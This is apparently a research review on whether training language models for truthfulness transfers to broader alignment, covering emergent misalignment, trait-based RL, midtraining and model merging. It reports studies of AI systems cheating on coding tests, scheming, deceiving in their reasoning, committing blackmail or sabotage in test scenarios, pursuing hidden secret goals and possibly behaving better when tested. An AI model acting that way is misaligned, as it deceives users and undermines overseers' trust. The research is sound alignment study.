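A model that already answers truthfully has little to learn from more true answers, so they may not improve it much even if false answers make it worse. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that OLMo 3 7B, an open model, gave aligned replies more than 95% of the time before any further training. Training it on wrong advice made over 40% of its replies misaligned. Even perfect training data could have improved the original model by less than five percentage points.

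An invented example shows why the persona account predicts this. Suppose a model treats its assistant as 99% likely to be an honest character and 1% likely to be a villain. The honest character gives true answers 99% of the time, and the villain gives them half the time. After one true answer, the probability of the villain falls from 1% to 0.5%. After one false answer, it rises to 34%. Models may not calculate anything like this, but almost any character would give a true answer, so it is weak evidence of which character is speaking.

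Controls in studies of insecure code show the same imbalance. Costa and Vicente trained four models on either secure or insecure code and scored their replies to unrelated questions from 0 to 100, where 100 is fully aligned.

| Model | Before training | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
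| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on secure code raised GPT-4o's score by 2.5 points, barely changed GPT-4.1's, and lowered both Qwen models' scores. Some of the loss after training on insecure code may therefore come from the training process itself, at least for Qwen.

Even appropriate training data can cause harm. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example suited its own context, but models carried the behaviour into contexts where it was inappropriate. On questions about gender equality, the share of misaligned replies rose from at most 3.4% to between 29% and 51%.

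Training on good data from a narrow domain helps more when the model behaves worse to begin with. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on correct health advice. After 35 training steps, only 0.5% of its replies were misaligned. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had learned to be helpful but not to refuse. After training on 500 helpful answers and 500 safe responses to a single kind of harmful request, such as harassment, the model became safer across a broad set of harmful requests, including kinds the researchers had removed from the training data.

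Neither experiment shows that grounding would improve a finished assistant. The first repaired damage from earlier training, and the second taught safe responses instead of factual accuracy.

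## Does training for truthfulness improve behaviour elsewhere?

Training a model for truthfulness alongside other good traits has improved its scores on many unrelated tests, but no known experiment shows that truthfulness alone would do this. The strongest evidence for the combined effect is a 2026 OpenAI study that trained a model for fifteen traits at once. Experiments that come closer to isolating truthfulness or honesty have found narrower effects, and one found almost no difference between training on true answers and training on false ones.

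### True answers about unrelated facts

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), Joshi, Rando and colleagues trained Alpaca, an early open assistant, on true answers to about 650 TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the other 164. The training answers contained no facts that could help with the test. For example, learning that blood type doesn't affect personality wouldn't help a model judge whether one day's weather reflects the climate.

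They trained another copy on false answers to the same questions. They trained two more on the same number of ordinary questions and answers from TriviaQA and MS MARCO, a collection of search-engine questions. The table gives the share of truthful answers. People graded the answers in the last two columns.

| Training | TruthfulQA, automatic grader | TruthfulQA | Misconceptions from another benchmark |
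|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

Joshi and colleagues nearly doubled Alpaca's truthfulness on TruthfulQA by training it on true answers. The gain also appeared in subjects they had left out of training, and a quarter of the training data was enough to produce it. They concluded that Alpaca already represented a truthful persona, and that training made it answer in that persona by default.

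The results outside TruthfulQA are much weaker. On the other benchmark, which had only 83 questions, true answers raised the score by five points, with a margin of error of more than ten. False answers lowered it by 23 points, too much to be chance. Some of the gain on TruthfulQA may also come from habits that suit that test, since many of its questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer.

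Training on ordinary trivia didn't help. The team had expected this, because most trivia questions have no popular wrong answer that would separate a reliable speaker from an unreliable one. Alpaca probably carried over a habit of rejecting popular misconceptions to new subjects, rather than a general habit of giving correct answers.

A small artificial experiment suggests when this kind of transfer is possible. Researchers trained a tiny model from scratch on equations from invented speakers. Each operator in the equations had a true and a false meaning. When some speakers in the data always used the true meanings, the model predicted that another reliable speaker would do the same for an operator the training data never showed that speaker using. It did not do this when every speaker used the true meaning of some operators and the false meaning of others.

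These experiments cover only truthfulness, in the sense of factual accuracy. They don't show whether Alpaca also became more helpful or less willing to assist with harmful requests.

### Fifteen traits in 5% of the training

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, looked for this broader kind of transfer. They chose fifteen traits, which fall roughly into five groups:

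- **Honesty:** being truthful, showing assumptions and uncertainty, and not quietly breaking rules to reach a goal.
- **Human control:** accepting correction or shutdown, and taking initiative only in steps that people can review and reverse.
- **Caution:** planning for what could go wrong, and keeping future options open.
- **Fairness and protection:** noticing imbalances of power, resisting decisions based on status, applying the same standards to everyone, and protecting people's safety and dignity.
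- **Usefulness:** reading the user's situation, staying calm and firm in conflicts, fitting a lot of practical help into a short answer, and exploring alternatives before settling on one.

A language model wrote the training conversations by combining a trait with one of twelve domains, such as law, health or creative writing. Each conversation had its own rubric listing what a good answer should do and avoid. The model being trained earned rewards for beneficial behaviour.

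In one example for truthfulness, a user is writing a blog post about curcumin, a compound in turmeric, as a treatment for Crohn's disease. The assistant has previously cited a 2020 trial with large benefits, but the user can't find it. The user asks whether the trial is real and wants only claims that they can defend. The rubric has four requirements:

1. Clearly retract the claim about Crohn's disease.
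2. Don't invent citations, links or precise figures.
3. Summarise the evidence with suitable confidence, and separate Crohn's disease from ulcerative colitis, a related illness.
4. Offer only claims that someone can check.

In the sample answer, the assistant withdraws the claim because it can't verify the trial. It explains that the evidence is stronger for ulcerative colitis and suggests calling curcumin "promising but unproven" for Crohn's disease.

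This rubric rewards honesty in handling the retraction, medical knowledge in the summary, and an overall answer that is useful to someone writing a blog post. It doesn't test faithfulness, because the prompt contains no source.

The team then trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing. One received only OpenAI's standard RL tasks, while the other received trait conversations in place of 5% of those tasks. On new conversations about seven of the traits, the standard model averaged 40.6 out of 100 and the trait model averaged 60.7. For truthfulness, they scored 37.1 and 54.2.

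Those conversations closely resemble the training data, so the more important results come from 53 other tests, on topics such as deception, cheating, safety and health advice. The trait model did better on 44 of them, including *MASK*, which measures lying under pressure and which none of the grounding methods had targeted. Its average advantage across all 53 tests was 9.1 points. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 gains and three losses were statistically significant.

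The error bars reflect variation between test questions, not between training runs. If one run went unusually well by chance, many scores could rise together and all look significant. Repeating both runs several times would rule this out.

### Training on health conversations alone

In a stricter test, the 5% consisted entirely of health conversations with rewards for beneficial behaviour. The remaining 95% was identical for both models. The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 tests outside health, by an average of 11.3 points over all 19. Fourteen gains and one loss were significant. These are four of the results, with higher scores meaning better behaviour:

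| Test | Standard training | With health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 13.6 | 40.0 |
| Not deceiving in its written reasoning | 59.5 | 66.3 |
| Questions about its goals and preferences | 94.0 | 98.3 |
| General misalignment | 84.0 | 87.7 |

The last difference could be due to chance. Also, several of the 19 tests measure similar things, including at least three on cheating in code, so the 17 improvements do not mean that 17 separate abilities improved.

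In the reverse experiment, the team removed all health and science conversations from the trait data, and the model still improved on health and mental-health tests, some of which use rubrics written by doctors.

These runs are good evidence that the effect carries over from one subject to another. They don't show that training one trait, such as truthfulness, improves another, such as fairness, because the training on health conversations rewarded beneficial behaviour in general. A model that learned to be honest, cautious and fair about medicine may simply have carried all three traits over to code.

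### Other explanations for the gains

The improvement depended on the reward, not just the conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations, but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, whereas the original trait model improved significantly on seven. A developer therefore can't expect these gains just from adding difficult conversations to the training mix, because the reward also has to favour the right behaviour.

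Refusals explain part of the improvement. The trait model refused 23.9% of requests on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the standard model. In ordinary chat, it refused 2.7% versus 1.5%. On requests that neither model refused, the trait model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 11.0 points.

That average overstates the improvement elsewhere, because seven of the 20 tests measure traits from the training data. Scores on those seven rose by about 20 points on average, and scores on the other 13 rose by about six. The table shows some of the variation.

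| Test | Refusals, standard model | Refusals, trait model | Change in score without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (a trained trait) | 2.1% | 3.2% | +16.7 |
| Impossible coding tasks | 3.4% | 1.7% | +21.8 |
| Emotional reliance on the assistant | 7.0% | 40.0% | +12.6 |
| Medical questions | 0.7% | 8.5% | +7.8 |
| Deceptive use of tools | 14.5% | 30.6% | +7.2 |
| Following OpenAI's published rules for its models | 13.5% | 24.1% | +1.6 |
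| Scheming (secretly working against instructions) | 27.3% | 37.4% | +0.2 |
| Deception in written reasoning | 11.5% | 17.7% | −0.3 |

Refusals fell in coding, so they can't explain the gain there. But when both models answered, the trait model was no better than the standard one at avoiding scheming or deceptive reasoning. The health-trained model's gain on deceptive reasoning could also come from more refusals, since this breakdown covers only the model trained in many domains. Refusing is sometimes the right response to these tests, so such gains may be real, but refusing more often is different from answering more honestly.

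Even when it didn't refuse, the trait model sometimes overrode the user's request. One user described itchy eyes and congestion every spring, and wanted a definite diagnosis instead of a list of possibilities. The standard model replied that it was classic hay fever. The trait model said hay fever was the most likely cause, but it couldn't diagnose the user for certain online. The second answer is more careful, though many people with hay fever would prefer the first.

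The trait model might also have learned to recognise tests and behave better during them. The team checked this with the 16 tests, out of 53, that draw on real user traffic. The trait model did better on 14 of the 16, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. Its average gain on the other 37 tests must therefore have been about 11.5 points. The difference could mean that the model recognised artificial tests, or that the real conversations left less room for improvement.

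The trait model did not become less capable, which is good news for developers, who often worry about an alignment tax. It scored 4.7 points higher than the standard model on graduate-level science questions and 7.1 points higher on realistic software engineering. Its gains in competition mathematics and instruction following were smaller and possibly due to chance. It is slightly puzzling that a few conversations about traits would make a model much better at software engineering. The two runs may have differed in some way that had little to do with the traits, which is another reason to repeat them.

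### Resistance to harmful prompts and training

Trait training also made the model harder to push into bad behaviour. The team tested this by prompting each model to play a particular character and averaging its scores over five health and mental-health tests.

| Prompt | Standard model | Trait model |
|---|---|---|
| No added character | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| Careless medical adviser | 14.4 | 33.6 |
| Character that gives forbidden mental-health advice | 18.4 | 42.3 |
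| Careful medical adviser | 48.3 | 54.8 |

The harmful characters lowered the trait model's scores much less than the other model's. The careful adviser helped both models about equally, so the trait model hadn't just become worse at following prompts. The comparison is fair because both models had the same amount of RL.

A second test used weaker evidence. The team trained models on bad medical advice, which normally causes emergent misalignment, and measured how many points the models lost.

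| Test | Model without RL | Trait model |
|---|---|---|
| Health conversations | 35 | 31 |
| Health conversations with professionals | 30 | 21 |
| General misalignment | 36 | 8 |
| Questions about its goals and preferences | 46 | 7 |
| Following OpenAI's published rules | 27 | 16 |

Both models became much worse at giving health advice, but the trait model kept most of its good behaviour elsewhere. However, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the trait model with one that had received no RL. Any large amount of RL, even on mathematics and coding alone, might make a model's behaviour harder to change. They acknowledge this, and the standard model from their other experiments would have been the obvious comparison.

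### How much of this is due to truthfulness?

This study can't show how much truthfulness contributed, because the team never trained it without the other fourteen traits. If every trait had an equal share of the data, truthfulness would have made up about a third of 1% of the training. The gains could come mostly from caution, from accepting correction, or from the combination. The health-only run doesn't isolate the effect of truthfulness either, because it changed the subject of the conversations and didn't single out a trait.

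The study is even further from testing faithfulness to a source, though some of its examples suggest that broad training can improve grounding. In one test, a user asked for an encyclopaedia-style paragraph that presented a hospital explosion as a confirmed airstrike and described the crater. The user's only sources were neighbourhood videos and activists' statements. The standard model attributed the airstrike to those sources, but described the crater as circular and several metres wide, details the user had not given. The trait model reported the airstrike as an allegation and added that there had been no independent forensic analysis.

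This is only one chosen example. It suggests that training for good character might make a model more careful with sources, but it can't show that training a model to be careful with sources gives it a good character, which is the effect a developer of grounded models would hope for.

### Reading about good behaviour

Besides rewarding a model for good behaviour, developers can give it good traits by training it on documents about AI systems that behave well. They often do this in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the training that makes a model into an assistant. The results so far are mixed.

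Korbak, Raymond and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *How Far Does Alignment Midtraining Generalize?*, using a model about the size of o4-mini, an earlier reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose the aligned action, such as a film plot in which an AI monitor decides to be honest. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents about AI systems that choose the misaligned action, and a third copy skipped this stage. They then trained all three to reason through mathematics, coding and question-answering tasks, with no safety training.

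On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copy trained on aligned documents scored best and the one trained on misaligned documents scored worst, as expected. The differences mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. On five of seven chat tests, the two copies trained on documents scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy that had skipped the stage. All three averaged about the same in tests where they worked as agents. The copy trained on misaligned documents even did best on a test of concern for human well-being. Korbak and colleagues suggest that training on either kind of document may make alignment more prominent to a model, which then learns good behaviour more easily.

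The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., 2026), which found that they improved a model's usual behaviour. But they did not protect the paper's models against emergent misalignment, and all four became misaligned after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

Anthropic has had more success with training on documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on stories about admirable AI systems and documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have. This cut the rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%, and the improvement in alignment lasted through later reinforcement learning.

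The difference could be due to the documents' content, the training that followed, or both. OpenAI's documents described what fictional AI systems did, while Anthropic's described a whole character and the reasons behind it. OpenAI's later training contained nothing about alignment. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that documents can change what a model learns from later alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training adopted different values because they had first been trained on different specifications. Without later alignment training, the documents may have little effect.

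Kutasov and colleagues also found that training a model on examples of good behaviour worked better when the assistant in those examples explained its values. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on thousands of similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced this only to 15%. When the assistant also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

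A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked at least as well, even though they were quite unlike the test. But the quality of the answers mattered a lot. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate was 19%. If the same holds for truthfulness, training on correct answers may transfer less than training on answers that explain why accuracy matters, but nobody has compared the two.

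### Experiments closer to a single trait

No independent team is known to have repeated OpenAI's trait experiment. The closest outside test used a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, and gave less encouraging results. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained this model to follow five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer certain cheeses. The last two were easy to measure because the model didn't already have these preferences. Training had three stages: documents about the rules, example answers, and RL with another model judging whether each answer followed the rules.

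The model learned the rules about America and cheese almost perfectly. It also cheated less on simple writing tasks, but about as often as before on a test with impossible coding tasks. In scenarios designed to elicit harmful behaviour, two of the three trained versions acted harmfully somewhat more often than the original. The rate of lying on *MASK* fell after the first two stages, then returned close to its original level after RL, even though honesty was one of the rules. OpenAI's larger model had improved on the same kinds of test. The difference could be due to model size, training data or how good behaviour was rewarded.

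Three other experiments come closer to isolating truthfulness or honesty. *Models Don't Seem to Be Dishonest in the Way Humans Are* (Africa and Pfau, 2026) had Qwen 2.5 32B guess bloggers' gender from their posts and explain its reasoning. The researchers trained one copy on explanations that ended in the right answer, and another on the same explanations with the final answer changed to the wrong one.

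They then tested the models on questions about topics that the Chinese government censors. Training on either the true or the false answers reduced the use of the government's framing by about 14 points, so the improvement can't all be credited to the answers being true. The result also held for a Gemma model. This doesn't contradict the harm from training on known falsehoods, because guesses about a stranger's gender aren't much like firmly held facts. But it suggests that training on correct answers isn't enough to make a model more honest elsewhere.

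*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* describes a way to change a model's honesty without training. It identifies a pattern in Llama-3.3-70B's internal activity that separates honest from dishonest accounts of the model's own failures, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. Pushing the activity towards the honest side raised the model's scores on the honesty benchmark *MASK*, reduced deception in a game between several AI players, and restored honesty in a version of the model with emergent misalignment. Honesty about one kind of failure therefore carried over to quite different situations. But these are all tests of honesty, so they don't show that a more honest model also behaves better in other ways.

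Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 in only one kind of honesty, which was to reply truthfully when a user asked whether an answer was true. The training used 385 school-level questions, each once with a correct answer and once with a false one. They then gave the model long tasks with a secret goal, such as getting a student's email address while working as a tutor, and told it not to reveal the goal.

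When asked directly, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret goal. The version trained to admit mistakes almost always admitted its secret goal, and rarely confessed to one when it had none. However, it was just as likely as the original to carry out the goal. The training made the model more open about what it was doing but did not improve its behaviour.

A further experiment separated honesty from accuracy. The researchers chose difficult questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer, so it apparently believed that answer. When they trained one copy to call the wrong answer false, which was accurate but contradicted its belief, most of the new openness about secret goals disappeared. When they trained another copy to call the wrong answer true, in line with its belief, much of the openness returned.

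This matters for grounding because documents often contradict what a model believes. Training it to state the documented fact could make it more accurate, but these results suggest such training may not teach it to be honest about other things.

The system prompt told the model to keep the goal secret, so the model might also have confessed because it had become less obedient. When system instructions conflicted with a user's request, the trained model followed the system instructions 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li, Phuong and Tan traced this drop to the false answers in the training data and doubt that it is the main reason for the confessions. They still recommend future tests in which a model can be honest without disobeying anyone.

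## Can alignment be built from separately trained skills?

Developers can train some parts of alignment separately, but they can't assume that combining them will produce an aligned model. Separate training is attractive because it turns a vague goal into ordinary engineering. One team would teach a model to keep to its sources, another would teach it to refuse dangerous requests, and another would teach it to write useful answers. If the model later started inventing drug doses, the developer would need to repair only its grounding.

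This plan works only if three things are true:

1. The developer can measure each skill by itself.
2. Training one skill doesn't damage the others.
3. When two skills call for different answers, a rule can decide between them.

The rival view is that training shapes a single character. If so, a model that learns to be careful with documents also becomes a little more careful, or more timid, in conversations without them. Each team's work on its own skill would then affect the other skills too.

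### Measuring a skill by itself

Many tests of alignment partly measure general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined this in 26 chat models from 2024 and earlier. The title means presenting ordinary gains in capability as gains in safety.

They first gave each model a capability score, based on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and language. The score is the first principal component of the results, which means the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model. This one number captured 71% of the variation in the 12 tests. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and calculated the rank correlation:

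ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) )

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a safety test. Four of them differ by one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
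|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral rules | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Rejecting popular misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Writing answers that a model grader likes | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Writing answers that people like | 0.62 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

TruthfulQA scores correlated with capability about as strongly as maths scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college-entrance tests, correlate with each other. Comparing two unrelated models on TruthfulQA therefore mostly shows which one is more capable. Comparing a model with a compute-matched baseline mostly avoids this problem.

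The tests at the bottom of the table measure a model's tendencies rather than its knowledge, and more capable models did worse on them. Ren, Basart and colleagues suggest this distinction but warn against relying on it without checking, because intuition is a poor guide to which test scores correlate with capability.

Even two measures of the same skill can behave differently. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, is part of honesty. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. A model with 90% confidence and 90% accuracy scores 0.09, while one with 60% confidence and 60% accuracy scores 0.24, although both are perfectly calibrated. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure that uses only the gap between confidence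 and accuracy. Developers need the second kind of measure to assess calibration separately from accuracy.

### Do good behaviours rise and fall together?

If a single character controlled a model's behaviour, models that did well on one alignment test should tend to do well on the others. Before training any traits, Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for this pattern in 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5. They scored the models on 33 tests of deception, cheating, sycophancy, factual accuracy, health advice and other behaviours, and calculated the rank correlation between each pair of tests.

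The average correlation across all 528 pairs of tests was weak, at 0.107. At that level, a model's rank on one test accounts for only about 1% of the variation in ranks on the other. The average was still higher than chance would produce. When the team shuffled each test's scores among the models 10,000 times, the average fell between −0.019 and 0.029 in 95% of the shuffles.

The results behind the average also vary a lot. Two tests of sycophancy agreed closely, as did two tests of whether a model notices that it lacks information, but two tests of cheating did not. A developer therefore can't assume that tests with the same label measure the same skill.

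The first principal component of the 33 tests explained 28.2% of the variance, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% in the shuffled data. The shuffled figures are that high because, with only 13 models, some tests correlate by chance. The tests do seem to share a factor, but about 72% of the variance lies outside it. The factor also had some predictive value. When the team calculated it from 32 tests and used it to predict the models' ranks on the remaining one, the average correlation was 0.288.

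Capability tests correlate much more strongly with each other, with an average correlation of 0.675 between pairs of tests in *Safetywashing*. Part of this difference comes from the choice of models. *Safetywashing* covered models ranging from half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of 2024. OpenAI's 13 models are more alike, so noise affects their ranks more. If random error makes up half of the variation in each test, a true correlation of 0.2 shows up as about 0.1.

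The result closest to grounding is a correlation of 0.85 between the score for beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, caution and fairness, and OpenAI's internal test of factual accuracy. The same score had a correlation of 0.84 with a test of deception and 0.76 with a test of following OpenAI's published rules. With 13 models, 0.85 is very unlikely to be chance, even as the highest of 32 correlations. It looks like evidence that accuracy and good character go together.

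However, truthfulness is one of the seven traits in the score, so some of the overlap is built in. Successive models from one company can also improve on both measures without any transfer between them. Suppose a company releases five models, and before each release one team improves the data for factual accuracy while another improves the data against deception. Accuracy rises from 60 to 65, 70, 75 and 80, and the deception score rises from 40 to 50, 55, 70 and 75. The rank correlation is 1, even if neither team's work affected the other's score.

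Shuffling can't rule this out because it treats the models as unrelated, when in fact they share data, methods and staff, and the later ones benefit from more of everything. Jagadeesh and colleagues removed the part of each score that three tests of science, mathematics and software engineering could predict. The average correlation fell from 0.107 to 0.063, still above chance, and the first component's share was almost unchanged at 28.8%. This corrects for capability, but not for the company putting more work into every kind of alignment at once.

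### Adding weight changes together

To find out whether skills interfere, researchers have to train them. One approach takes modular building literally, by training a separate copy of the model for each skill and merging the copies afterwards. Every copy starts from the same weights, so the developer can subtract the original weights from the trained ones to see what each round of training changed. In the simplest kind of merging, the developer adds these changes back to the original:

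merged weights = original weights + a × (change from skill A) + b × (change from skill B)

The numbers a and b control how much of each change to include. Here is an invented model with three weights, using a = b = 1:

| Weight | Original | Change from accuracy training | Change from safety training | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.10 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | −0.30 | +0.08 | −0.06 | −0.28 |

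The first two weights keep the full change from one skill. The two changes to the third weight have opposite signs and nearly cancel, so the merged model loses most of what both copies learned there. Many merging methods therefore drop some changes before merging. Dropping the safety change to the third weight gives −0.22, which preserves the accuracy training but weakens safety.

Skills can interfere even when they change different weights. Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, 0.50 and 1.00. Accuracy training alone raises the first weight to 0.60, which raises the output from 0.50 to 0.60. Safety training alone lowers the second weight to 0.80, which lowers the output from 0.50 to 0.40. If these effects simply added, they would cancel and leave the output at 0.50, but a model that merges both changes outputs 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48. A real model multiplies and transforms billions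 of weights in many layers, so nobody can tell from the weight changes alone how a merged model will behave.

### Merged models against mixed data

The usual alternative is to train one model on data for all the skills together. In *Mix Data or Merge Models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They used DPO on ten sets of preference pairs, sorted into five groups: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, and two combinations. For merging, they trained one copy of the model on each group and combined the five copies, trying 13 methods, including a new one called RESM. For mixing, they trained one model on a selection from all ten sets, trying three ways of choosing the selection.

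Their measures differ from the definitions used so far. "Honesty" measures factual accuracy, as the share of answers without a hallucination. "Helpfulness" averages eight tests, seven of which are exams in mathematics, coding, science and general knowledge. The eighth, MT-Bench, grades conversation on a ten-point scale, but the average treats its scores as if they were out of 100, so an extra point on MT-Bench raises helpfulness by only an eighth of a point. "Harmlessness" averages the share of safe answers with the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answers. The table lists these two shares separately.

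| Training | Helpfulness | No hallucination | Safe answers | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 58.8 | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 |
| Llama, honesty pairs only | 59.0 | 54.7 | 92.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama, harmlessness pairs only | 58.8 | 53.3 | 92.4 | 27.9 |
| Llama, best mixture | 60.4 | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 |
| Llama, best merge (RESM) | 59.6 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 |
| Mistral, original | 41.7 | 62.2 | 78.1 | 74.7 |
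| Mistral, honesty pairs only | 40.6 | 65.2 | 84.0 | 60.8 |
| Mistral, harmlessness pairs only | 41.9 | 59.0 | 85.4 | 69.5 |
| Mistral, best mixture | 42.5 | 62.1 | 81.9 | 75.3 |
| Mistral, best merge (RESM) | 43.2 | 61.5 | 84.3 | 80.3 |

Yang, Jin and colleagues conclude that training for honesty and training for harmlessness weaken each other. But in the rows for single skills, training on honesty pairs raised the share of safe answers by one point for Llama and six for Mistral. The combined harmlessness score fell because the models also refused more harmless requests, and for Mistral this drop was 14 points. Honesty training seems to have made the models more cautious in general, with both dangerous and harmless requests. These changes are measured against the original models, so preference training of any kind might have had some of the same effect.

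The paper's overall score averages the relative gains in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. For Llama, RESM gained 15.0% and the best mixture gained 10.2%. More than three quarters of RESM's gain came from harmlessness. That improvement came entirely from answering more harmless requests, since the share of safe answers fell. RESM also did better on hallucination, but the gap of 2.6 points on 500 questions could be chance. The mixture had better exam scores and more safe answers.

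For Mistral, RESM did better than the best mixture on everything except hallucination. On hallucination it trailed by only half a point, but all 13 merges scored below all three mixtures. Overall, RESM gained 3.4% and the best mixture gained 1.5%.

The choice of merging method mattered more than the choice between merging and mixing. Simply adding the weight changes gained only 2.8% for Llama and 0.6% for Mistral. Only RESM and the method it builds on were well ahead of the best mixture for both models. Both methods split each layer's changes into a few main directions and adjust those directions so that changes from different copies overlap less. Merging also had more chances to get the top score by luck, with 13 attempts compared with three for mixing.

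Training skills one after another, as a developer who builds them separately might do with each new release, worked worst for accuracy. The team trained both models on pairs for helpfulness and honesty, then on pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness, and finally on pairs for helpfulness. Llama's share of answers without a hallucination rose from 53.5% to 56.0% after the first stage, lost that gain in the second by falling to 52.2%, and ended at 53.2%. Mistral's share fell from 62.2% to 61.3% after the first stage and 56.4% after the second, then ended at 57.4%.

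Wu, Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with passage tasks and general instructions, where mixing the data (the starting point for RESET) prevented most of the loss. Training one skill can damage another, but how much depends heavily on what else the training includes and how the developer combines the results.

### Similar gains, different side effects

A developer who checks only the target skill can't see which other behaviours have changed. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, tried to measure these changes for values such as security, power, tradition and hedonism. They wrote scenarios set in 12 countries, each with an action that expresses or suppresses a value, and asked four models to judge the actions on a five-point scale. They then pushed each model towards or away from one value and asked it to judge the actions again. They did this mostly with prompts containing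 two, four or eight examples, and for Qwen3-4B they also used SFT and DPO.

The gain is the average change in the target value on a scale from −1 to 1. The tax measures how far the ten values move together from one scenario to the next:

tax = √( Σ R(u, w)² ) ÷ √10

R(u, w) is the rank correlation between the changes in values u and w across scenarios. Suppose two interventions both raise security by 0.1. With the first, the other values change at random, while with the second, conformity rises and stimulation falls whenever security rises. Both produce the same gain, but the second has a higher tax.

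With two-example prompts that favoured security, DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 0.08 with a tax of 0.11, and GPT-4o-mini gained 0.07 with a tax of 0.15. In a DPO run that trained Qwen to give less weight to power, two checkpoints had similar gains (0.105 and 0.109) but different taxes (0.134 and 0.158). Tradition, conformity and security were often among the values that moved most closely with the others.

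These differences are small, and the formula as written can't produce them because it includes each value's perfect correlation with itself, which would make every tax at least 1. If Chen and Shen left those terms out and changed nothing else, a tax of 0.12 means a typical correlation of only 0.04 between two values.

The study also can't establish whether SFT or DPO has milder side effects. According to its text, SFT produced the higher gain, but in its results SFT barely changed the target value, with gains between −0.08 and 0.03, while DPO's gain reached 0.125.

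The word "tax" can mislead as well, because the measure counts every coordinated change, including beneficial ones. If training a model to be truthful also made it fairer in the same situations, the tax would rise, even though most developers would welcome the change. The modest lesson is that equal success on the target doesn't guarantee equal side effects. The study did not include faithfulness or factual accuracy among its values.

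### One character instead of many skills

The rival view predicts this kind of interaction and offers an explanation for its direction. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the most detailed version, extending the persona explanation of emergent misalignment to an assistant's behaviour in general. On this account, post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the trained model behaves.

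This also explains some odd but harmless behavior. A model trained to use archaic names for birds later said that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the late 19th century. A person who uses those names probably lives in that period, but we would not have predicted the model's answer if we had thought of bird names as a separate skill.

Descriptions of a character can have a similar effect. Researchers trained a model on sentences stating that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German. When told that it was Pangolin, the model replied in German, although its training contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that an assistant picked up traits from characters whose situations resembled its own, even though the model was trained only on third-person stories about people. Training meant only to improve a model's fiction could therefore change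 how the model treats users.

This account implies that two grounding methods with the same faithfulness score could have different side effects. For example, one method might train an assistant to report a leaflet's misprinted dose and point out the misprint, while another might train it to copy the dose without comment. Both could produce faithful summaries, but the first encourages a careful character, and the second one that doesn't care what the leaflet means. The careful character would help users more with other requests. This is an inference from the theory, and nobody has tested it.

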